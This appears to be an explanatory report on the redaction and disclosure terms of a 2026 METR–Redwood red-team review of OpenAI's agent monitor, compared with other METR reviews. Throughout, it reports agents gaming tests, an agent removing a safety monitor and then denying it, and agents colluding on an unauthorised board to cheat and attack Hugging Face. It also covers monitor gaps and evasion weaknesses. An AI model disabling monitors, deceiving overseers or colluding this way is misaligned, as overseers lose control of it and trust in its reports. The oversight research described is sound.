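# Confidentiality and redaction terms of the 2026 METR–Redwood review of OpenAI's agent monitoring

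## What did METR and Redwood Research review at OpenAI?

In July and August 2026, David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR and Redwood are nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. The two researchers presented their findings in a 61-page full report for OpenAI's research and security staff. On 22 October, METR published a short public summary, from which OpenAI had the right to redact material it judged confidential.

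### The company and the two evaluators

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, makes the chatbot ChatGPT, the GPT series of AI models and Codex, an agent that writes and runs software. Its staff also use these models, including some the company has not released, for their own work.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, according to Semafor) began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit at the end of 2023. Many people know it for its graph of how long a task AI models can complete, which 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes as the most closely watched measure of AI progress. Much of METR's work is testing models before release. Its listed publications for 2026 include evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as well as several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In August, METR announced that it had raised about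 $71 million in commitments in six months and said the money would pay for evaluating monitoring systems, among other things.

Redwood Research works on what it calls AI control, which means ways of using AI models safely even when nobody can be sure the models will behave as their makers want. In this review, METR and Redwood both acted as evaluators, which are outside organisations that examine an AI company's models or safeguards.

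OpenAI had practical reasons to give METR and Redwood access. Engineers tend to test a safeguard against the failures they had in mind when they built it, and a newcomer with the same code may try something else. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) quotes a comment to Reuters in which OpenAI said that the findings "helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system". Outsiders also have little reason to take a company's word about its own safeguards. A test by people it does not employ ought to count for more, at least if those people are free to report what they saw.

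Public promises have since added some pressure. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, after Anthropic had made the same pledge. That month OpenAI also signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, and it now presents its newer outside reviews as a way of honouring those commitments. OpenAI announced these reviews on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They involve METR again, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. But the pledge and the Accord came after Rein and Kaufman had finished, so neither can explain why OpenAI admitted them in July.

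### Agents, misalignment and the monitor

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions as well as answering questions. It can run commands, edit files and call other programs, then use the results to choose its next step, often for hours and without a person checking each step. This makes agents useful to a company that writes a lot of software, but a mistake or bad decision can have effects before anyone notices.

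Constantin (2026), in *Outside evaluators found ways OpenAI’s agents could slip past its monitor*, defines misalignment as "when a model acts against what its makers intend". It need not involve malice. For instance, an agent told to make a failing software test pass might delete the test. Some cases are more worrying. Constantin mentions a report from 21 October that an agent at OpenAI, running on the model GPT-6 Astra, removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so.

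OpenAI has also described misaligned actions by its own models. In a post on models that work for long stretches, it reported testing new safeguards, including a monitor that could pause an agent's session and alert the user. Its staff replayed a small set of internal settings in which a model had earlier pursued misaligned actions, this time with the safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of those actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity.

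Agents inside an AI company are a special concern because they may work close to the company's code, computing power and security controls. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considered whether such agents could begin a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR assessed whether the agents had the means to do harm, whether they might try, and whether existing safeguards would stop them. It concluded that internal agents at that time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity.

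No staff could read everything that a large company's agents do, so OpenAI has a second AI model review its agents' activity first, following a prompt (a set of written instructions). The model flags signs of misalignment, and a person then looks at the case. Here, "monitoring system" means this whole arrangement. It can help only with activity that reaches it, and only as long as the agents cannot switch it off or mislead it.

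Rein and Kaufman's task was to red-team the system. They would play the attacker, in this case one of OpenAI's own agents, and look for ways around the system so that OpenAI could fix weaknesses before a real attacker found them. Rein had spent three weeks earlier in the year testing similar systems at Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours, the red-teamer's task there was to imagine being an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. METR (2026) reported that the Anthropic exercise found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

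### Three weeks on the premises

The exercise at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. Rein and Kaufman (2026) write in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that its two main aims were to estimate how much of its agents' activity OpenAI monitored and to find out whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. Neither aim involved measuring how often the monitor detects misbehaviour that is clearly visible in the activity it checks, which would require a different kind of test.

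Rein and Kaufman had far more access than evaluators usually get. They could read OpenAI's internal codebase, the monitor's prompts and configuration, and internal documentation. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Bot Mutiny reports that these staff came from the monitoring, safety-systems and security teams. Outside testers normally send a new model tasks and study its responses, so they have to guess at design flaws from the system's behaviour. With this material, a tester can look for those flaws directly.

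OpenAI kept close physical control in return. The researchers worked on OpenAI's own devices, which "never left the premises", and had an escort on site, Constantin writes. Such conditions are unsurprising for visitors who can read a company's source code, but they also affect disclosure, because notes on those devices presumably leave the building only by a route that OpenAI controls.

Rein and Kaufman studied the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it, but they did not evaluate those changes. They also worked separately from the METR team that investigated how OpenAI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That incident coincidentally became public on the first day of the exercise.

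METR called the exercise a pilot of deep access for outside researchers. It had agreed with OpenAI beforehand to publish only a brief, general summary, and it did not present the result as a full public account of the monitoring system. Such a pilot can succeed by showing that outsiders can do useful work inside a company without compromising its security, even if the public learns little.

### What the researchers found

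METR estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of one category of agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. This category covers requests that internal agents sent to models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through the Responses API, which programs use to call OpenAI's models. For requests in this category from internal Codex agents, the estimate was 99.2%. METR attached "substantial uncertainty in both directions" to the 75% to 94% range, and it excluded one group of internal agents because it could not tell how much traffic they produced.

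In Bot Mutiny, "eligible" traffic means traffic that OpenAI intended to reach a monitor. Errors or bugs could still keep some of it from getting there. METR estimated that a single gap had probably left on the order of 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July 2026. If so, the share that a monitor examined in those months was closer to 90% than to 99%. The estimate is rough because OpenAI had not logged the data METR needed to make a better one. OpenAI's staff had noticed the gap before the evaluators arrived, and they closed it during the exercise.

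Bot Mutiny notes that in March OpenAI put the share of its coding-agent traffic outside the monitor's coverage at less than 0.1%. METR's estimates are for a different period and do not describe the same coverage, so they do not prove the March figure wrong. But a reader who had seen only OpenAI's number would hardly have expected a gap of 10% a few months later.

Some findings were reassuring. Information the researchers saw at OpenAI suggested that the monitor failed with an error on fewer than 0.2% of requests. With a few minor exceptions, the monitor also received an agent's full trajectory, meaning everything the agent itself had seen.

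The researchers also discovered several previously unknown weaknesses that could in principle have let agents avoid or disable the monitoring. In at least one case, limits on their access kept them from checking whether any agent had done so. Such weaknesses matter even where coverage is high, because the coverage percentages are based on ordinary traffic, and an agent trying to escape notice would not spread its actions evenly across that traffic. METR therefore holds that the system must, in words that Constantin quotes, "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from OpenAI's own agents.

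OpenAI has told METR that it has patched all the weaknesses the researchers identified that affect its production safeguards. It has also described significant later changes to what the system is meant to cover. METR wrote of both statements, "We have not evaluated these claims", and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI’s Internal Monitoring System* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, repeats the caveat. There is no particular reason to think that OpenAI's statement about the patches is false, but nobody outside the company has tested it, and it leaves out any weakness that OpenAI considers to be outside its production safeguards. The public summary appeared ten weeks after the exercise ended. By then readers had an independent account of the system as it had been in July, but only OpenAI's own account of the system as it was in October.

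Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the review to settle such doubts unless OpenAI chooses to provide the code, the prompts and the cooperation of its staff. Outsiders therefore depend on what the two researchers could report. The terms let OpenAI remove material and gave the researchers no right of their own to describe what it had removed.

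## Who received which version, and what could OpenAI remove?

Rein and Kaufman's findings exist in three versions. OpenAI's researchers and security staff received the 61-page full report. The leadership of METR and Redwood received a 38-page redacted internal copy, and everyone else can read the public summary on METR's site. Rein and Kaufman, who wrote the full report, are the only people outside OpenAI known to have seen all of it.

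### The full report and the two shorter versions

Rein and Kaufman say the full report went to OpenAI researchers and security staff, which leaves open whether any executives or directors also read it. This version was for people who could act on the findings. To fix a weakness, security engineers need to know which part of the system is at fault and how to reproduce the problem. OpenAI had little reason to cut anything from it, since the secrets in the report were its own.

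OpenAI redacted the internal version before it left the company. According to Bot Mutiny, this redacted copy went to the leadership teams at METR and Redwood, so they did not receive everything their own people had written. METR had used a similar arrangement for Rein's earlier exercise at Anthropic. It reported that Anthropic received his 26-page report and that some METR staff received a redacted version.

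An internal copy is useful even with redactions, because someone other than the researchers should check that the evidence supports the findings before an organisation publishes them under its own name. The leadership of METR and Redwood could check only what OpenAI had not redacted. Rein and Kaufman were presumably not free to tell them what had been removed, since the redactions would then have had little point, but the confidentiality terms that bound the two personally are not public.

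The public summary lists Rein and Kaufman as contributors and gives METR as the author to cite. Bot Mutiny describes it as a small subset of the full report. The summary contains the coverage estimates, the reassuring results and an outline of the weaknesses. Cross (2026) reports in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* that METR also used it to set out some ideals for monitoring systems in general, such as requiring explicit approval for any unmonitored request.

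The version that METR's and Redwood's leaders saw is 23 pages shorter than the full report, a difference of a little over a third, but the page counts don't establish what share of the text OpenAI removed or how much it mattered. If OpenAI blacked out words and left the layout alone, heavily redacted pages still count as pages, and the true share could be much higher than a third. If it deleted passages and closed up the text, the drop in page count reflects the amount of text removed but not its importance. Twenty pages of code or log output might contain little that a manager at METR needs, while one deleted sentence might contain the fact on which a conclusion depends.

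### An agreement to publish little

METR and OpenAI agreed before the exercise that METR would publish only a brief, high-level account. Nobody yet knew what Rein and Kaufman would find, so the summary's brevity is not a sign that they found something alarming and OpenAI then insisted on a shorter account. The agreement also meant that METR gave up the option of a long public report before it knew whether the findings would deserve one.

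This term also makes redactions harder for outsiders to recognise. If the full report has several pages on a minor fault that the public summary doesn't mention, a reader cannot tell whether METR left it out for brevity or OpenAI removed it.

The "high-level" findings METR published were specific. They included percentages, dates for the largest gap and an explanation of what the estimates excluded. However, some readers will have seen these findings without learning of the terms. The Reuters story, as Claims Journal carries it, includes METR's caveat about the fixes and describes the exercise as a pilot, but does not mention that OpenAI could redact the account.

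### What OpenAI could redact

OpenAI could remove any material it considered confidential or sensitive "in its sole discretion", a phrase that Bot Mutiny quotes from METR's post. In a contract, a party with sole discretion over a decision normally doesn't need the other side's agreement. METR could presumably have argued that a passage was harmless, but OpenAI would have made the final decision. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Cross mentions an outside person or committee that could have settled a disagreement.

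OpenAI's right to remove material also covers a wide range. Companies usually have a fairly settled idea of what is confidential, such as source code or the details of an unreleased model, but "sensitive" is a looser term. The exact location of a weakness is sensitive because an attacker could use it. News that a weakness had gone unnoticed for months might also be sensitive, but mainly because it is embarrassing. The right as METR describes it does not distinguish between these cases, and OpenAI alone decided what counted.

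OpenAI had the right to redact everything sensitive, but the summary contains some evidence that it did not do so. OpenAI let METR publish the estimate that one gap had probably left about a tenth of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored for a period, and report that two visitors had found several new weaknesses in three weeks. A company trying to remove bad news would have cut these findings first. But they are evidence only about what OpenAI allowed. METR has not said how many passages OpenAI removed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it redacted lightly or heavily.

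The reported terms let OpenAI remove text but not add sentences or rewrite conclusions. Removal alone can still change what a text conveys. For example, an evaluator might write that a safeguard worked in every test except those on one product. If the company removes "except those on one product" as confidential, the remaining sentence is false.

### METR's endorsement of its findings

METR says it endorses each finding it presents, which gives readers one assurance against that kind of distortion. The statement places no obligation on OpenAI, but it carries some weight because METR could not honestly have endorsed a finding that a redaction had made false. It would have had to drop or reword the finding.

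The endorsement applies to each published finding separately. It doesn't claim that together they give a fair picture of the unpublished ones. An evaluator with ten findings could publish the four mildest and truthfully endorse each one. METR's summary is clearly not a selection of the mildest findings, but readers learn that from its contents, not from the endorsement.

Bot Mutiny attributes the endorsement to METR. Kaufman's name is on the summary, but neither Bot Mutiny nor Cross reports a separate endorsement from Redwood as an organisation. METR's leadership received only the redacted internal copy, so the endorsement must rest partly on trust in the two researchers wherever OpenAI had removed the supporting detail. Managers seldom recheck all the evidence behind a report they approve, but in this case METR's leadership could not have rechecked the missing parts.

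The endorsement does not extend to OpenAI's own statements, such as its assurance about the patches.

### Whose consent a description needed

METR could publish a description of what OpenAI had removed only with OpenAI's agreement. It had no *unilateral* right to do so, and Cross, citing Reuters, similarly writes that the evaluators could not "independently disclose" the redactions. Neither source supports the broader claim that the contract forbade METR to mention redactions at all.

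METR lacked the right to describe OpenAI's redactions. Cross's verb, "disclose", could also mislead by suggesting a much larger right, to reveal the facts that OpenAI removed, which no company that redacts a report would grant. An evaluator with a right to describe redactions can write, for example, that the company removed the technical details of two weaknesses and that neither would change the evaluator's conclusions. Readers of that sentence learn how far to rely on the rest of the report, but nothing that would help an attacker. Under the terms of the OpenAI exercise, METR could draft such a sentence, but OpenAI could refuse it.

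METR calls its standard form of this assurance a redaction summary statement. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's report on the Hugging Face hack, has one at the top. The statement makes an exception for anything marked in the text and otherwise reads, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." The Frontier Risk Report, for which METR worked with four AI companies, has a similar line near its beginning.

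The company could have made unmarked redactions without contradicting these statements, provided that the evaluator considers them unimportant. Readers cannot see the missing material, so they need the recorded judgement of the evaluator, who has seen it.

The October summary begins with the dates and purpose of the exercise and has no redaction summary statement at the top, whereas the Hugging Face report of 26 August has one above its first paragraph. The terms are enough to explain the difference. Even a statement that nothing important is missing describes the redactions, so METR could not have added one without OpenAI's consent. Whether METR asked for consent is not public. OpenAI evidently accepted such a statement in another review that summer, since the Hugging Face report came out about two weeks after Rein and Kaufman had finished.

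### One redaction, seen by three groups of readers

METR did tell readers about one redaction. The public summary includes a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions from the monitor, and Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI redacted the details. Constantin also reports this redaction. The next sentence in her article appears to describe the weakness itself, though it is easy to misread as reporting a second redaction. Bot Mutiny mentions a redaction for only one item in its list of weaknesses.

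METR had no "unilateral" right to describe redactions, yet this note contains a short description of one. OpenAI may have consented to it, or the terms may have always allowed METR to mark where something was missing, as long as it did not characterise what was removed. Nobody outside can tell which is right without the contract.

OpenAI's security staff were in the best position to understand the weakness. The full report was written for them and presumably explained the problem in enough detail for an engineer to reproduce it. They could also question Rein and Kaufman during the exercise and read the relevant code. They could then judge how serious the weakness was, write and test a patch, and look for signs that an agent had already used the weakness, as far as the company's records allowed.

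How much the leaders of METR and Redwood knew about the weakness depends on whether the redacted internal copy kept the details, and neither organisation has said publicly whether it did. If it did, METR's leaders could judge for themselves how serious the weakness was before endorsing the finding, though they could not pass on their reasons. If OpenAI removed the details from that copy too, the leaders may have known little more about the weakness than the public does now. They would still have had the surrounding pages and long experience of how careful their own researchers are.

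Readers of the public version know that the weakness existed in the system as it stood in July, and they know its effect and rough scale. They also know that OpenAI withheld the details and that METR stands by the finding. They can infer, for example, that an agent that knew of the weakness might have escaped the monitor on a large scale.

The published outline does not give enough detail to show how likely that was. A weakness that an agent could stumble on during ordinary work is much more worrying than one that takes inside knowledge and careful preparation, and readers cannot tell where this one falls between the two. They cannot be certain of the fix either. OpenAI's assurance covers weaknesses that affect its production safeguards, probably including this one, but as METR relayed it, the assurance is only about the group as a whole. Someone at OpenAI could answer these questions by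 reading a few pages of the full report.

### What METR expects next, and what is still private

Cross reports that the evaluators expect greater transparency in future exercises. This is a mild comment on a client's terms, and it does not commit OpenAI to anything. It suggests, though, that METR saw the terms as a concession needed for a first attempt and would not want them to become the model for later exercises.

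In its November announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI wrote that it had "preliminarily agreed" to another METR assessment of its monitoring. Two other evaluators in that announcement have obtained permission, which METR did not have in July, to tell the public about limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records OpenAI's agreement that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

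Neither METR nor OpenAI has published the contract for the July exercise. The public knows its terms only from METR's short description and press reports based on it. METR has no obvious motive to make its position sound weaker than it was, so there is little reason to doubt the outline. But such a short description leaves out the clauses that would decide hard cases. The contract may define "confidential" and "sensitive", or it may let OpenAI decide what they mean. It may set a deadline for OpenAI's review, which would help explain the ten weeks between the end of the exercise and the public summary. It may also specify how long the two researchers must keep silent. It is also unclear whether METR and Redwood accepted identical terms.

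The history of the redactions is also private, including whether OpenAI removed one set of details from the public summary or many, whether METR objected to any of the cuts, and whether any objections succeeded. OpenAI's November announcement has separate sections on dispute resolution and publication, so the newer reviews at least have a published procedure. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Cross describes one for the July exercise.

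## How do these terms compare with those of other reviews?

Bot Mutiny says that in "some other METR engagements" METR had a right to describe redactions, which leaves unclear how common that right is. METR has disclosed at least some of the terms of six other reviews it carried out between August 2025 and August 2026. The contracts are private, so any comparison depends on what METR chose or was allowed to disclose.

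### Tests of OpenAI's models

METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 mainly tested whether the model could cause serious harm by automating AI research or by copying itself and running without human control. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny, because test results can mislead if, for example, a developer has trained a model in a way that hides one of its abilities. METR (2025) wrote in a progress report that OpenAI's answers had increased its confidence in the results.

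OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication, and METR took some material out. Lucas Sato of METR later said in an online discussion of the report that the redactions covered details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. He added that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

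The list is three lines long and reveals nothing OpenAI would want to protect, but a suspicious reader can see from it that the missing material was not, say, bad test results. A year later, in the monitoring exercise, METR could not have published such a list without OpenAI's agreement. It is unclear whether METR had a right to publish the 2025 list or whether OpenAI didn't mind. The list appeared in a comment thread, so someone who read only the report would have missed it.

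OpenAI's control over METR's model evaluations went beyond redaction. METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max began with a note that METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". METR (2026) used the same sentence about GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, a month before Rein and Kaufman arrived at OpenAI. In principle, the power to approve a whole post is stronger than the power to cut passages, because a company can withhold approval over anything, including a conclusion it dislikes. There is no sign that OpenAI did so. Sato thought such a review reasonable for the GPT-5 report, which was public and "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

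### Reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

Anthropic has twice asked METR to comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions. Both times, METR was checking a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the models themselves that could contribute to a later catastrophe.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave a small METR team the redacted and unredacted versions of the report. METR examined how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, and whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests with the public's. It also considered whether any redactions mattered to its disagreements with the report.

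Anthropic removed technical details of how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far some of its internal research had progressed. It marked every redaction in the text. METR agreed with its reasons, which were to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information.

METR also said which redactions mattered. It agreed with Anthropic partly on the basis of an estimate of how much more computation had gone into training Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic withheld both from the public but, on METR's recommendation, added a note to the published report saying that it had shared them with METR. Readers can't check the estimate, but they know that it exists and which of METR's judgements depend on it.

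METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) followed in March and covered Claude Opus 4.6. This time there were five redactions, four of which Anthropic attributed to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought the safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It accepted all five redactions but wrote that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The criticism is mild, but the public rarely gets to read any criticism of a redaction from someone who has seen the redacted text.

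These comments covered only the gaps in Anthropic's report. In private correspondence, Anthropic also gave METR information that did not appear in the report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it.

METR had to send its own reviews to Anthropic before publishing them, because the two organisations had a mutual non-disclosure agreement. In 2025 Anthropic made no changes. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic was checking for leaks of confidential information, not approving METR's conclusions. In 2026 METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. METR could tell readers whether anything had been redacted, and it did so, adding that the missing information was not essential to any major conclusion.

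Under its 2026 terms with METR, Anthropic could veto publication of the review altogether, a power that nobody has reported for the OpenAI review. METR said that it wanted future agreements to drop such vetoes and limit companies to redactions. A veto can block a whole review, but it is harder to hide than a redaction that readers aren't told about. Anthropic could hardly have used its veto unnoticed, since it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way.

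### The test of Anthropic's monitoring

Rein's three weeks at Anthropic in early 2026 are the closest match to the OpenAI review. He did much the same work there, and his METR colleagues likewise saw at most a redacted version of his report.

METR's first public account, in March, was only a few paragraphs long. METR wrote that Anthropic had already patched some of the vulnerabilities but gave no estimate of how much activity Anthropic monitored. The October summary of the OpenAI exercise is considerably more informative.

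But in May METR published much more about Anthropic in its Frontier Risk Report, which quoted Rein's private report at length. Rein suspected that at least 5 to 20 or so basic flaws remained in the monitoring system. He expected it to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but thought it was much less likely to catch any particular attack.

METR also published a test in which AI models had to tell good plans for evading Anthropic's controls from bad ones. The best model was right 59% of the time, not much better than guessing. A human specialist got about 90% on a sample of twelve questions. So although the same appendix gave reason to worry about the safeguards, it also gave reason to think that agents of the time were poorly equipped to exploit the flaws.

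METR has disclosed very little about the terms of the exercise most similar to OpenAI's. It has not said who redacted the internal version (presumably Anthropic), on what grounds, or whether METR had a right to describe the redactions. The exercise does show that a company can let an evaluator publish frank findings about its monitoring system a couple of months after a cautious first announcement.

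Something similar may yet appear for OpenAI. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, shows no fuller account up to 5 November, but the summary had come out only two weeks earlier. METR tentatively planned another multi-company risk report for late 2026, which would be a natural place for one. OpenAI would presumably have to agree, because METR had promised to publish only a brief account.

### Four companies and one public report

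The Frontier Risk Report is the best documented of these reviews, because METR described its limits in unusual detail. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public information about itself METR could use, and METR wrote the public report.

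No company had a right to approve that public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. As a courtesy, the companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date. In response to their comments, METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

For the Frontier Risk Report, the companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. This is about as broad as OpenAI's right in the July exercise to remove anything it considered confidential or sensitive. Unlike in the July exercise, METR decided what to tell readers about the redactions, and it mentioned those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

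METR admitted that this test was subjective. It also disclosed that companies had removed some interesting details that supported its key claims, and that it had not marked these gaps or qualified its redaction summary statement because of them. Such a statement at the top of a METR report therefore does not mean that the company removed little.

Any company could also leave the project without public notice before it had approved the use of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left. This is a larger concession than any reported about the OpenAI review, where the public knows which company METR and Redwood examined.

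METR made other concessions that do not appear in any contract. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. In the spring, OpenAI took part in a project that let METR decide when to tell readers about redactions, but it did not give METR that right in July.

### The Hugging Face investigation

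The Hugging Face investigation also involved OpenAI, METR and Redwood and took place in the same summer as the monitoring exercise, so differences between companies cannot explain why the two had different terms.

In July, OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can exploit software flaws. Some of them set up an unauthorised message board and used it to help each other cheat. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI had not released.

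Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood employee working as a METR contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data and run more experiments. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they worked from a copy of over 70,000 items that agents had posted on the main message board, and from roughly 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's work and its unedited reasoning.

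The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in connection with the attack. METR and Redwood could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI also set the period, officially 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from the last week. The scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

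OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. METR also edited the emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI had commented.

The redaction summary statement at the top of the report covers missing information but not the changes in tone. Sato's assurance about GPT-5 had covered both. Tone matters because the same facts can come across as a curiosity or a near disaster, depending on the wording. METR disclosed that it had changed the tone, so a sceptical reader can allow for this, but it is hard to know how much to allow without seeing the earlier wording.

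METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but the company covered the cost of the AI models that the investigators used to go through the material. METR estimated this cost at about $400,000 at OpenAI's public prices. OpenAI published its own report based partly on the investigators' work, but they did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

#### Criticism and replies

Some readers were glad the investigation had happened but thought it was far too small. They wanted to know why three people had looked mainly at one week, when related misbehaviour had begun earlier and continued later. The investigators also could not say whether the episode was part of a wider pattern or what in the agents' training had caused it. These two questions seem to matter most for predicting the next incident.

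Critics also objected to the methods. The investigators could not query the main model, so they could not test how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances. With little time and many transcripts, they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read them, and one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. METR reported that one AI analyst had described an agent's deceptive act in misleadingly mild terms, but found no evidence that the analyst had done so intentionally.

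The harshest critics would not call the report independent at all, because OpenAI could redact it and would decide whether to invite the same people back after the next incident.

Others replied that OpenAI had twice extended the visit when the first data proved inadequate. OpenAI also said that its own researchers could not use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That makes it less likely that OpenAI was singling out the investigators, though it doesn't make up for the experiments they could not run. Some defenders thought that a limited outside report was much better than having only OpenAI's version. The critics would probably agree, but they were comparing the review with a plane crash investigation, in which the airline does not choose which week of records the investigators can read.

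Much of the critics' evidence came from the report, in which METR disclosed what was out of scope, which model it could not query and where its AI analysts had made mistakes. The summary of the monitoring exercise also describes what the researchers could not measure or check.

### The terms side by side

The table lists the reviews by date. "Unknown" means that neither METR nor press reports about the review have disclosed the term. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that its general policy is to accept no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have provided access and free use of their models.

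| Review | Who held the full text | Who could redact, and on what grounds | Could the evaluator describe redactions? | Redaction summary statement | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation (August 2025) | METR, which wrote it | OpenAI reviewed the report because of sensitive information; exact grounds unknown | METR did so afterwards; whether by right is unknown | No line of that name known; Sato gave an equivalent assurance | None, under METR's general policy |
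| Review of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report (October 2025) | Anthropic and a small METR team | Anthropic, to prevent misuse and protect commercial information; it also checked METR's review for leaks | Yes, at Anthropic's request | No line of that name, but a full discussion of the redactions | None, under METR's general policy |
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage risk report (March 2026) | Anthropic and a small METR team | Anthropic, for intellectual property and public safety; it could also redact sensitive information from METR's review or veto it | Yes | No line of that name, but an equivalent assurance | None, under METR's general policy |
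| Test of Anthropic's monitoring (March 2026) | Anthropic and Rein; some METR staff had a redacted version | Unknown | Unknown | None in the March post | Unknown for this exercise |
| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | METR; each company received its own private report | Each company, for any non-public information about itself | Yes, where METR considered them highly relevant | Yes | None, under METR's general policy |
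| Test of OpenAI's monitoring (July–August 2026) | OpenAI's research and security staff, Rein and Kaufman | OpenAI, for anything it considered confidential or sensitive | Not without OpenAI's consent | None at the top of the summary | Unknown for this exercise |
| Hugging Face investigation (August 2026) | Unknown beyond the three investigators | OpenAI, for non-public information | METR did so; whether by right is unknown | Yes | None; OpenAI covered the cost of the AI models used |

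OpenAI's right to redact was normal. Every company whose terms are known had some power to keep confidential material out of what METR published, and several had more than OpenAI did in July. The companies in the Frontier Risk Report could also remove any non-public fact about themselves, and OpenAI's own staff had to approve METR's model evaluations, so "sole discretion" is less severe than it sounds. Giving the researchers' colleagues only a redacted copy was also not unusual, since METR accepted the same term at Anthropic.

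The unusual term was that METR had no right to describe redactions. METR is not known to have lacked this right in any other review in the table, although the table lists the position as unknown for three of them. In two of those three, METR did describe the redactions, or at least assured readers that they had not affected its conclusions. Only the Anthropic monitoring exercise might have had the same restriction, and METR later published long extracts from it.

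It is harder to say whether the promise to publish only a brief account was unusual. METR's first post about Anthropic's monitoring was even shorter, but METR has not said whether it had agreed in advance to keep it short.

Evaluators seem to negotiate the terms of each review more or less from scratch, and the terms have not improved steadily over time. In May METR published a report that no company could veto, but in June it again needed OpenAI's approval for a post about a single model.

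### Does the kind of work explain the difference?

A test of a monitoring system exposes more sensitive information than a test of a model. METR's measurements of how well GPT-5 writes software are of little use to an attacker, and anyone with access to the model can run a similar test. Rein and Kaufman, by contrast, read OpenAI's internal code and produced a list of faults, any of which an attacker might have exploited before OpenAI fixed it.

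This is a good explanation for most of what OpenAI did, including the escort, the redacted internal copy and the missing technical details. Anthropic took some of the same precautions when Rein tested its system, although it had been more open than most companies about redactions in its sabotage risk reports.

OpenAI's lawyers may have worried that even a general description of the redactions could help an attacker. If an evaluator writes that a company has redacted four weaknesses in one component, an attacker knows where to start looking. The scope of the Hugging Face investigation also fits this explanation. OpenAI accepted a redaction summary statement there, but the agreement had ruled out any assessment of its safeguards. The monitoring exercise was entirely about safeguards, and METR had no right to describe what was missing.

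Still, a redaction summary statement would not have revealed anything of the kind to an attacker. The October summary is already more useful to an attacker than such a statement would be, because METR gave the effect and rough scale of the weakness whose details OpenAI had redacted. METR's Frontier Risk Report includes both a redaction summary statement and Rein's findings about the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring.

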